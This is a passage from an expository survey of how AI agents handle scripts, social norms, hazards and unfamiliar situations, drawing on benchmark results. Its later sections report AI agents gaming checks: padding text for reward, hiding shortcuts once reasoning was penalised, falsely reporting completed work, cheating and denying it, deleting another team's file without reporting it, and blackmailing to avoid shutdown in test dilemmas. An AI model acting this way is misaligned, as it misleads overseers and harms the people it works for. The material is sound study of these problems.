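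Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort the failures by cause. As guidance became more explicit, failures to recognize the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials to 32.8% and then 12.5%. Failures to balance the norm and the goal rose from 6.8% to 18.0% and then 21.9%. A human reviewer who could see GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with 81% of those checked, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

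This matters for anyone who adds prohibitions to an agent's instructions. "Don't interrupt" rules out one way of getting directions without supplying another, and a model may treat it as a reason to give up. A script includes both the acceptable way and the order of events (for example, *pay* comes between *eat* and *leave*), so it might cause fewer of these failures, though that would also need testing.

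### Facts about the scene and general rules

A model may break a norm because it doesn't know the rule or because it doesn't notice that the rule applies. To tell these causes apart, Zhao and colleagues used the same planner, Gemini 3 Pro, throughout and varied the information it received alongside the picture.

| Added information | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
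| Five rules retrieved from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| The category of norm | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| A hint from a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The retrieved rules came from NormBank, the collection of behaviors labeled by setting and role. A program searched it using the task, the location and the visible objects, and gave the planner the five best matches. These matches barely helped. A description of the relevant facts worked almost as well as the rule itself. For the road crossing, the description was only that a marked crossing was visible between the agent and its destination.

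Zhao and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant evidence in a scene is a bigger obstacle than access to general norms. Gemini 3 Pro behaved much better once a person had pointed out the crosswalk, which was already visible in the picture. This result fits Dreyfus's old objection that story programs depended on an author who had already picked out what mattered.

But the descriptions hinted at the norms. The private bedroom's description told the agent to consider whether it should enter even though the door was open, which is close to stating the norm. The bowl's description said that the food would dirty it and that there was a sink nearby. Mentioning a fact also suggests that it matters. A fairer test would add equally long descriptions of irrelevant facts, such as the color of the bowl, and see whether compliance stayed low.

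The weak result for retrieval is also hard to interpret, because nobody checked whether the five rules were relevant to the scene. If the search returned general library etiquette for a scene about a mop, the experiment tested the search program more than the value of knowing norms.

The small trained model, NormPredictor, took the picture and the goal as input and wrote a sentence or two about what mattered and which norm applied. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance. Without the picture, compliance fell to 36.7% and joint success to 15.8%, so the model did use the picture. However, its 1,100 training images covered the same 11 tasks and the same norms as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that it could identify what matters in a new situation.

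### What short synthetic scenes can show

NormAct's 550 scenes are variations on 11 situations, so a quirk in one situation affects 50 scenes. The scenes are also computer-generated, last at most three rounds of planning, and include no physical movements or relationships that develop over time. An agent in a real kitchen would have much more to notice, but also more chances to correct itself, for example when someone asks who left the tap running.

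The scoring rules are simple, and some are too generous. In the toy task, speaking to the person blocking the way counts as both reaching the goal and keeping the norm. So an agent that says hello and never gets the toy scores full marks, which may help explain the 97%. In the drinks task, an agent that does nothing complies perfectly, because not picking anything up counts as keeping the norm.

Other rules may be too strict. Many people would leave a bowl on the table for a while after eating, especially in someone else's home. Zhao and colleagues made sure every scene had an acceptable solution, but they didn't report how people would score. The 24.7% is therefore best compared with the 63.8% for the same scenes with the rule stated, which doesn't depend on what a person would have done.

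### Choosing the right action in a video

If models fail mainly because they don't generate the acceptable action, they should do better when it is listed as an option. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of real people. The model is given a short clip, chooses what the person filming should do next from five options, and then chooses the best reason. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there, which is both safe and cooperative.

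The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video it scored 22.1%, slightly worse than always choosing the same option, so the questions can't be answered from their wording alone. The researchers also read the explanations that two models gave for 100 questions. Perception caused less than a quarter of the errors, and most of the rest came from misjudging which behavior was acceptable or which norm should take priority. Priority errors made up a larger share of the better model's errors. Similarly, in NormAct, the conflict between norm and goal became more prominent once models recognized the norm.

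The human score is somewhat inflated. Two validators checked every question and the researchers settled disagreements, while an earlier stage had removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. The annotators all lived in the United States, so the answers counted as correct reflect American norms. Even so, the gap of almost 39 points is too large for these choices to explain.

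Rezaei and colleagues had more success with retrieval than Zhao and colleagues did. Showing GPT-4o the five most similar cases from the collection raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random cases raised it only to 41.3%. The similar cases were worked examples of what to do in a comparable scene rather than general rules. An agent may find it easier to reason from a similar case than to work out which of five general rules applies, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

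### Results for newer models

The models tested in EgoNormia date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones do better on at least some of its questions. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reused 543 of those questions in which another person is visibly doing something. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 66.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced the option "none of the above" with the other person's action, accuracy fell to 32.4%, and the model chose that action for more than half of the questions. Using an action from an unrelated video instead lowered accuracy only to 62.6%.

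In their own test, Jung and colleagues used photographs in which copying someone else is clearly wrong. One shows a baseball umpire's viewpoint, so hitting the ball is the wrong choice because that is the batter's job. GPT-5.4, one of the planners in NormAct, scored 66.1%, while the only person tested, who answered a sample of 200 questions, scored 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or wait, but only 50.9% when it was to do something.

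This problem affects scripts as well as norms, because each role has its own script. A model that can correctly describe the steps of a restaurant meal could still start clearing tables because the waiter is doing it. *NoRA* (2026), a later test of norms in first-person scenes, covers GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on finding a norm and, separately, on following it. An agent joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, that has an arbitrary rule nobody explains. The rule might require people to leave by a particular door or queue in a zigzag. When anyone breaks it, a red cross visible to everyone appears on that person. The agent has 200 steps to work out the rule, and must then complete new tasks without breaking it.

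Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of the test episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%. Humans averaged 88.0%, counting only the best performance for each rule. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore follows a stated rule well in a simple grid, whereas the planners in NormAct both followed the rule and achieved the goal only half the time. The comparison is loose, because NormGym describes the scene in text as well as pictures and its agents only have to walk and wait. NormGym also tests whether models can discover norms, which the models in NormAct probably already knew from training.

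Models' beliefs about these rules improved most after they were penalized themselves, less after they saw another penalized, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could come within six squares of a member of another group. It saw others do so 173 times without a penalty, but gave up the belief only after it was penalized for one of its own moves. By contrast, the three-year-olds described earlier often inferred a rule from a single action by an adult. Li and colleagues trained a small model, raising its success on rules it hadn't seen from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

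## Tests in changed and unfamiliar situations

Most surprises on a real errand are changes to a familiar activity, and they are smaller than the unexplained rules of NormGym. A restaurant meal, for example, can change in four ways, and each needs a different response.

| What is new | Example | What should change | What should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constraint | The diner can't eat nuts | What the diner asks and orders | Eating, then paying |
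| A fact | The restaurant no longer takes cash | How the diner pays | Paying before leaving |
| A hazard midway | Another diner collapses | The next action | Settling the bill eventually |
| The norms of the place | Tipping gives offense here | The tip | Paying the bill |

In every row, part of the script should change and the rest should stay the same. A good test therefore changes the situation and checks both parts.

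### An added constraint

A constraint rules out the usual way of doing something without changing the basic goal, so "bake a cake" might become "bake a cake without eggs". In *Distilling Script Knowledge from Large Language Models for Constrained Language Planning*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built CoScript, a collection of 55,000 scripts for constrained goals. Because the large models of the time sometimes wrote plans that ignored the constraint, the researchers had a language model write more scripts than they needed and used a filter to remove the bad ones.

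*Chain-of-Specificity* (2024) argues that CoScript has too few constraints to represent complicated instructions. The number of constraints matters because each one is another chance to fail. If a model respects each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will respect all five constraints on an errand only 77% of the time.

Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023), in *PlaSma*, allowed any condition that could be put into words, such as a closed store, an injury or the lack of a sharp tool. They trained smaller models on examples generated by GPT-3 and had them either write a plan that met a condition or revise an existing plan to meet it. Revising is closer to what an agent has to do when it learns of a problem after starting.

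Crowd workers judged 300 plans from each model, checking whether each had the steps needed to reach the goal under the given condition. The best small models succeeded 93% of the time when writing a plan and 86% when revising one. Missing steps were the most common error. Workers had a separate category for trivial answers, such as adding the step "find money" to a plan for someone who has none.

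One published example is about emptying a dryer's lint trap that is too hot to touch. The plan written from scratch calls for unplugging the dryer and picking up the trap with a heat-resistant glove. The revised plan calls for a glove on the hand that reaches for the trap, but then has the other hand lift out the lint, without mentioning a second glove. The revision addressed the obvious danger of touching the trap but perhaps missed the danger in the next step.

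These models are now several generations old, and current ones write much better plans. But the workers judged only whether a plan would succeed. "Take money from the coats by the door" is theft, even though it is less trivial than "find money" and would let a diner pay for the meal.

### A changed fact

A changed fact can affect steps that don't mention it. *ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with knowledge editing, techniques for changing one fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. In one example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The old script for a visitor from China includes a ticket to Paris, a Schengen visa, a hotel in Paris and a flight to France. The ticket, hotel and flight have to change, but the visa doesn't, because Italy is also in the Schengen area.

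The researchers took scripts based on the old fact and cut each one off just before the first mention of the old answer, for example after "Buy a flight ticket to". They then checked whether the edited model gave a higher probability to Rome than to Paris. Scripts about neighboring facts should not have changed, so a visitor to the Louvre should still fly to Paris. GPT-4 also rated how well complete scripts fitted the new fact, from 1 to 7. These are the results for Llama 3, a small open model:

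| Method | Prefers the new fact when asked directly (%) | Prefers it within a script (%) | Keeps neighboring scripts right (%) | Fit of complete scripts (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.3 | 9.2 | 92.5 | 2.48 |
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 100.0 | 98.8 | 8.4 | 2.97 |
| ROME (changes the weights that store the fact) | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 4.32 |
| MEMIT (spreads the change over several layers) | 98.6 | 58.9 | 92.1 | 3.67 |
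| Stating the new fact in the prompt | 92.3 | 77.0 | 56.5 | 4.35 |

A model can give the new fact when asked and still fail to use it in a plan. Fine-tuning scored best within scripts, but only because the model gave the new answer almost everywhere, including where the old one was still right. Even the best methods averaged little more than 4 out of 7 for complete scripts. In one case, the researchers edited the fact of a man's native language from Dutch to English. The model edited with ROME did well on all the probability measures but wrote a script about Arabic.

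An agent on an errand is more likely to learn a changed fact from its instructions or a notice on the door than from an edit to its weights. In a smaller test of 100 cases, Li and colleagues gave larger models the new fact in the prompt. When the prompt also included script-based examples, the average score for fit rose from 4.55 to 5.44 for GPT-4o's scripts and from 3.65 to 6.06 for Claude 3.5's.

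Claude's low starting score may not be a fault, because the edits were false and the researchers suggest that the model resisted them as misinformation. An agent shouldn't believe everything it reads, but it should believe a restaurant's notice that it no longer takes cash.

### A hazard that appears midway

Some problems become visible only after the agent has started. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes 388 hazards in 161 simulated household scenarios. In one, an agent has to put an apple on a plate, but when it opens the cabinet, it finds that the plate is dirty. If the agent wipes the plate only after putting the apple down, the kitchen still looks right at the end, so a check of the final state would miss the mistake.

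The researchers therefore checked safety during the task. About a quarter of the requirements are precautions, which the agent must meet before a risky action. The rest apply afterwards, such as turning off a stove the agent has turned on. In a script, a precaution is an ordering rule (wipe ≺ place), while turning on the stove adds a new required event, turning it off.

The models saw pictures of the scene and chose among 18 actions, such as opening or placing something. They received three kinds of instruction: a general reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to list the risks before planning, and a statement of the exact safety requirements. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely.

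| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Exact requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

With only the general reminder, these three models took 17% to 30% of the precautions they triggered, but met more than 80% of the requirements that came afterwards. Lu and colleagues' plausible explanation is that an agent can infer from its record of past actions that the stove is on, but has to see the stain on the plate. Once the models knew the exact requirements, they took more than 90% of the precautions, so noticing the hazard was the main difficulty. *NormAct* found much the same for social norms.

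On average across the models tested, listing the risks first raised the share of safety requirements met by 9.3 percentage points but lowered task completion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks and did not complete more of them safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of safe completion rose by ten points, while its overall completion rate fell by about four.

Safety and completion don't have to conflict this much. When given the exact requirements, GPT-4o completed nearly as many tasks as with the general reminder, and Claude completed more. For these two models, much of the drop in completion seems to come from looking for risks without being told which ones matter. Gemini is an exception, since its completion rate was lowest when it was given the exact requirements.

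The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may notice more. The hazards are also familiar. A dirty plate in the cabinet is unexpected, but any model will have learned from its training that plates should be clean. The simulator includes only changes that the agent causes, so the tests don't cover events such as a person walking in, objecting or collapsing.

### A setting with different norms

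An agent can follow the usual script for an activity in a setting where it doesn't apply. To adapt, it has to recognize that the setting is different, identify what people do there, and give up a habit that worked everywhere else. Its behavior alone doesn't show which of these steps failed. In NormGym, where the rules were arbitrary, GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the rule, which suggests that finding out the local norm was harder for it than giving up a habit.

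A model may already have learned real customs, unlike those rules, but it learns some better than others. Brahman and colleagues warn that the goals and plans in their collection may reflect what people in English-speaking countries expect, because GPT-3 was trained mainly on English text. Raters from the same culture would be unlikely to notice this bias in the plans, so a high score would not rule it out.

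A better test would pair scenes that differ only in the setting. For example, an agent might finish a meal in New York, where the waiter expects a tip, and an identical meal in Tokyo, where a tip would be out of place. An agent that always tips or never tips gets half of these scenes right, so a scorer should give credit only when the agent gets both scenes in a pair right.

The pairs should also include misleading cues, such as customers' names. A Japanese family eating in New York still needs to tip, so an agent that switches scripts because of their names has relied on a stereotype instead of the setting. A similar pair could stay within one culture and change one visible circumstance, such as whether the person reading a book in a car is a passenger, who may read, or the driver, who should not.

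### Why probability is a weak guide

The right action in an unusual situation is often unusual too, like Sonja's school run. A designer might use the probability a language model assigns to text to choose what the agent does when its script runs out, but a filter that blocks all rare actions would block these appropriate ones as well.

Language models can't always use probability even to tell rare events from impossible ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to sentences differing in one word. These are their variants of "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …":

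| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The models usually preferred *doctor* to the impossible words. The hardest comparison was between words like *guest*, which make the event possible but off topic, and words like *medication*, which make it impossible but on topic. No model tested did better than chance, and on average they preferred the impossible sentence more than half the time, in both English and Mandarin. Larger models did no better. The researchers followed a series of models of different sizes through training, and none rose above chance on this comparison.

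Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on how typical a word is and how closely it relates to the topic. Both cues are useful during an ordinary meal, but less useful when an agent has to improvise. In an example the researchers borrow from an earlier study of people, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with leaves, which is unusual but works, whereas filling it with water would not.

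The tests were small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison, and the impossible sentences all had an object doing something only a living being can do. The models were also trained only to predict text. If asked, a current assistant would presumably answer that medication can't discover a cure. The results therefore count against using raw probability to choose or filter actions, but not against asking a model to reason about whether an action is possible and acceptable.

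### Training on examples or on reasons

Designers can't train an agent on every unusual situation, so they need training that carries over to new ones. Examples of good behavior aren't enough on their own, because an agent can draw different lessons from them. An agent that has seen a thousand diners pay might learn that the owner should get the money, or only that people who don't pay get caught. Either lesson would lead it to pay on an ordinary visit, but if it had learned only the second, it might leave without paying when the card reader is broken and nobody is watching.

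In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested models in fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI agent to do something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. For most comparisons, they averaged the rate of misbehavior over three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

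Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then made new examples by instructing the assistant to think carefully about things like ethics and honesty, and removed the instruction before training. In these examples, the assistant more often explained its values as well as resisting. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

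In a third set of examples, the user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. A data set of these conversations, about a tenth the size of the first data set, worked at least as well as the examples with reasons, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. This is the best evidence here that reasons carry over to new situations, because advising a person is quite different from acting alone.

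The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of other improvements. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Leaving out this step raised the misbehavior rate from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the explanations, the advice itself, or both.

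Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and described what they thought and felt. None of these stories was designed around blackmail. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Quixote, by contrast, gave its agents points for the events in a story and discarded the characters' thoughts.

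In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave, then trained them all on the same examples. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values, which supports the idea that models can learn different lessons from the same examples.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives reasons for caution about training at Anthropic. Lindsey mentions incidents where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, to anticipate how training will affect the behavior of future models.

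Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations close to the test has limits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained that way. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier, which learned from labels without reasons, also transferred poorly to new kinds of text.

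Giving a model reasons therefore seems to help it in new situations more than giving it examples alone, at least for serious ethical dilemmas. None of these experiments tested whether reasons also help when a card reader breaks or a queue forms in an unfamiliar way. In those situations the agent may have no temptation to resist, and its difficulty is working out what people expect.

### What an agent can do when the script runs out

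Schank's account of learning from failed expectations explains how an agent can do better next time, but the agent still has to respond to the current failure. It can fall back on a more general script, ask someone, stop, or reason from the purpose of the step it can't complete.

An agent in an unfamiliar kind of restaurant can fall back on the more general script of a purchase, in which the customer chooses something, pays and leaves. This is quick and keeps the main obligation, which is to pay. But general scripts leave out requirements specific to a setting. At a pharmacy, an agent following the script for an ordinary shop would pick up the medicine and offer money for it without handing over a prescription. The agent can also choose the wrong general script, like a guest who offers to pay for dinner at a friend's house.

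**Asking a person.** This is often what a polite newcomer would do, and it can supply a local norm that the agent has no other way of learning. It costs somebody's time. If *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *h* the harm a wrong guess would do and *c* the cost of the question, the agent should ask when

p × h > c

Suppose a question takes one minute and a wrong guess takes ten minutes to fix. The agent should then ask only if it is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If a wrong guess does a hundred times more harm, as it easily could with medicine, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 0.1%.

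The formula assumes that the agent knows it might be wrong, but an agent can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. In IS-Bench, GPT-4o named only 53% of the safety requirements when asked about risks before it started, although some of the hazards were not yet visible. Some agents also fail to ask when they should. In *NormAct*, some gave up on getting directions once they knew not to interrupt.

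Stopping is usually the safest choice before an agent has done anything, though it leaves the errand unfinished. Stopping halfway through can do harm. An agent that stops after turning on a stove leaves the stove on, and three quarters of the requirements in IS-Bench are of this kind. A diner who stops after eating still owes for the meal. A sensible rule would be to meet any obligations already incurred and then stop. A script helps with this because it records which required events have yet to happen. In an emergency this rule is too slow, because the agent should call an ambulance before it settles the bill.

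Reasoning from the purpose of each step can handle situations that no script lists, and it also identifies which steps can change. *Pay* is in the restaurant script so that the owner gets the money. If the card reader is broken, cash or a bank transfer has the same result, and so does coming back to pay the next day if the owner agrees. The visa stays in the Eiffel Tower script because its purpose is to let the traveler into the Schengen area.

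An agent may also interpret a purpose in the way that suits it. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that had the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that being shut down would prevent this, called blackmail "an ethical gray area", and treated the goal as a justification. It considered the purpose of its task but ignored the purpose of the norm against blackmail, which is to protect other people. An agent that departs from a script should therefore consider what the step does for everyone involved, including the owner who is waiting for the money.

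More reasoning can also reduce task completion, as GPT-4o's lower completion rate in IS-Bench suggests. A designer can limit this loss by letting the agent act on its own reasoning when a mistake would be minor and reversible, such as offering cash instead of a card. When a mistake would be irreversible, such as substituting one medicine for another, the agent should check its reasoning with a pharmacist before acting.

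## How agents and other people can game a script

Each event in a script is a short label for something people do for a reason, and an agent can do something that fits the label but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that understands why a restaurant wants to be paid can find another way to pay when the card reader breaks. But if it is only trying to get credit for the event *pay*, it can use the same flexibility to find something easier that still counts.

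### Satisfying the form only

An agent that has to complete the table-service sequence *enter, order, eat, pay, leave* could hand the cashier an expired card, which matches the label *pay* but leaves the owner unpaid. Quixote's robber similarly showed a gun, which the matcher counted as other events.

An agent can also report a step it never took, which earns the same credit if the checker reads only the agent's log.

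Collecting credit twice is harder when the agent has to move on to a new event after each reward, as in a trajectory tree. But a tree covers a single errand. If two agents eat together and each owes $40, both could log the same $40 payment, and each log would look complete.

Finally, an agent can do something harmful between two events. The script contains nothing between *eat* and *pay*, so an agent without money could take $40 from a coat by the door and then pay the bill. A complete script can be used to detect the thefts in Pharmacy World because the thieves skipped the purchase, but not this theft, because the agent completes every event.

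### Paying with an expired card

A checker may test only whether the required events happen in the right order. Suppose a customer enters a restaurant, orders, eats, hands over an expired card and leaves before the cashier notices that the payment has failed. All five events happen in the right order, so the checker accepts the sequence, and adding more ordering rules wouldn't change that.

A condition on the result does help. Let B be the amount on the bill and R the money the restaurant has received for that bill. The checker now accepts the meal only if the events are in order and

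R ≥ B

With the expired card, B is $40 and R is zero, so the checker rejects the meal. This result doesn't depend on why the payment failed or whether the customer meant to cheat. The table shows how the two versions handle other cases.

| What happens | Order only | Order and money received |
|---|---|---|
| The customer hands over an expired card | Accepts | Rejects |
| The agent logs a payment it never made | Accepts | Rejects |
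| Two diners log one $40 payment for two $40 bills | Accepts both | Rejects one, if a payment can count for only one bill |
| The customer pays with money from a stranger's coat | Accepts | Accepts |
| The bill includes wine that nobody ordered, and the customer pays it | Accepts | Accepts |
| The owner cancels the bill because the food was burnt | Rejects | Rejects |

The last row is a false alarm. The canceled bill makes B zero, so the condition on money holds, but the checker still requires the event *pay*. A designer could drop that event and check only the money. The checker would then accept the customer with the burnt hamburger, but it would also accept one who walks out and sends the money a week later without asking.

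Timing is also a problem, because money from a card can take a day or more to reach the restaurant's account. A checker that looked for the money as customers left would reject honest ones, and it couldn't wait for the money without letting everyone leave first. In practice the restaurant relies on the card company's approval, a step that stands in for the money's arrival.

The condition R ≥ B protects only the owner. To protect the customer from the extra wine, the checker also has to compare B with the menu prices of what the customer ordered. Protecting the coat's owner takes a third condition, about other people's property, which a designer would have to think of in advance.

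### Training against a judge of procedures

Writing such conditions for every activity would take a lot of work, so a designer might prefer a learned judge that reads a whole procedure and decides whether it would succeed. Chang and colleagues used such a judge to train three small language models on 100,000 of the procedures they had collected from how-to pages. For each goal, a model wrote eight versions of the procedure. A version earned reward if the judge found no critical failure in it, its steps were numbered correctly, and it was about as long as the original.

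All three models gained more than 10 points on the researchers' own measure, the percentage of procedures without a critical failure. The researchers also had two larger models grade the same procedures, to check that the three hadn't merely learned to write what one judge scores highly.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain, training judge | Gain, GPT-5 as judge | Gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
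|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3 | 37.9 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

Most of the gain remains when an outside judge scores the procedures, so the models probably did get better at writing them. But the gain was smaller in five of the six comparisons, and some of the difference may come from habits that only the training judge rewarded. GPT-5 is not fully independent, because the training judge was trained on about 73,000 of its verdicts. Gemini is the better check, and it still found a critical failure in 72% of the procedures that the trained 8B model wrote.

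The clearest sign of gaming came from preliminary runs without the reward for length. The 8B model's procedures grew to 1.53 times the length of the originals, and its score rose to 67.0, close to GPT-5's 68.0 on the same benchmark. Chang and colleagues had already noticed that rewording a procedure at greater length could raise its score even when they tried not to add information. Some of the extra words may have been useful, since missing times and temperatures count as failures, but an 8B model is unlikely to have nearly matched GPT-5 without gaming the score. With the reward for length, average length stayed within 6% of the originals.

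The researchers then tested whether the models had only learned the expected format. They applied the same training to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in its original training on text. The reward-based stage added 3.6 points to a version that was 10% of the way through and 20.3 points to the finished one. They argue that if the gains came from format, the early version should have gained about as much. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest format learning, such as numbering the steps, but weaker evidence against subtler gaming, because a model may also need to be fairly capable to work out what a judge scores highly.

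A second format test was less favorable. The researchers reasoned that gains from format should carry over to every topic, while gains in real knowledge should depend on the topics covered in training. Training the 8B model only on science, math and technology raised its overall score by 9.4 points, nearly as much as training on all 14 topics (10.1). The science-trained model gained 14.9 points on crime and law but only 8.4 on science itself. Training only on food and dining raised the overall score by 5.6 points. The science result is consistent with an improvement in format, but also with a general skill such as including every necessary detail.

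The memorization test was more convincing. The researchers trained Olmo models on data in which a set of web pages appeared between zero and ten times, then asked for the procedures those pages contained. One appearance raised the 7B model's score from 14.0 to 17.3 and the 32B model's from 33.3 to 39.3, but further repetition added almost nothing. Seeing the source therefore helps a little, but it can't account for a gain of ten points or more.

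None of these tests involved carrying out a procedure or measured whether the procedures treated other people acceptably. The judge read text, so a trained model could have learned to write "pay the bill" in the right place without becoming any more likely to pay. Chang and colleagues call the score a proxy that doesn't guarantee real-world correctness. The reward can also penalize caution. When GPT-5 declined to give instructions for a molecular biology procedure, the judge recorded a critical failure because the answer was useless for reaching the goal.

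### Shortcuts in current models

Penalizing an agent for gaming can make the gaming harder to detect if the penalty applies to what the agent writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

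These percentages have different bases. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80, so much of the 61% drop would be a change in wording. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever set the reward, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

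This was one small run, and it doesn't show how often an agent would game an everyday script. But it is relevant to any checker that reads the agent's own account. If a designer deducts points whenever the agent admits in its log to an unpaid bill, the agent may admit to fewer unpaid bills without paying any more of them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates below for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic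 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between the top two models means little, but the difference between 4% and 51% is far too large to ignore. Evidently, not all capable models cheat often.

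In one scenario, which resembles a script with a harmful act in the middle, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A script that required the event *file a report* would have caught the missing report but not the deletion. The rates compare models and don't show whether the same model cheats less when it has a script to follow. The example is also a software task, in which an agent may find more ways to cheat than it would at a pharmacy counter.

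False reports also occur in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that in about 2% of them the agent seriously misrepresented how well the work had gone. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Other agents said that a reviewing agent had given its approval when it had not. These claims closely resemble logging a payment that never happened. At a rate of 2%, an agent that runs 50 errands has a 64% chance of making at least one such report, if sessions are independent.

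Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably reveal whether it gamed the script. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### When other people know the next step

A script also makes an agent predictable, so a cashier can overcharge one that pays every bill it receives. The agent treats the cue for a step, in this case the bill, as proof that the step is due. People make the same mistake, since most diners don't check the addition. But thousands of copies of an agent may follow the same script, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

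Customer-service agents follow written procedures, but customers may ask for things the procedures don't allow. In *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent has to help while following the company's policy. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

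Inconsistency of this kind is useful to a dishonest customer, who can simply try again. If an agent wrongly grants a refund with probability q each time, the chance that it does so at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

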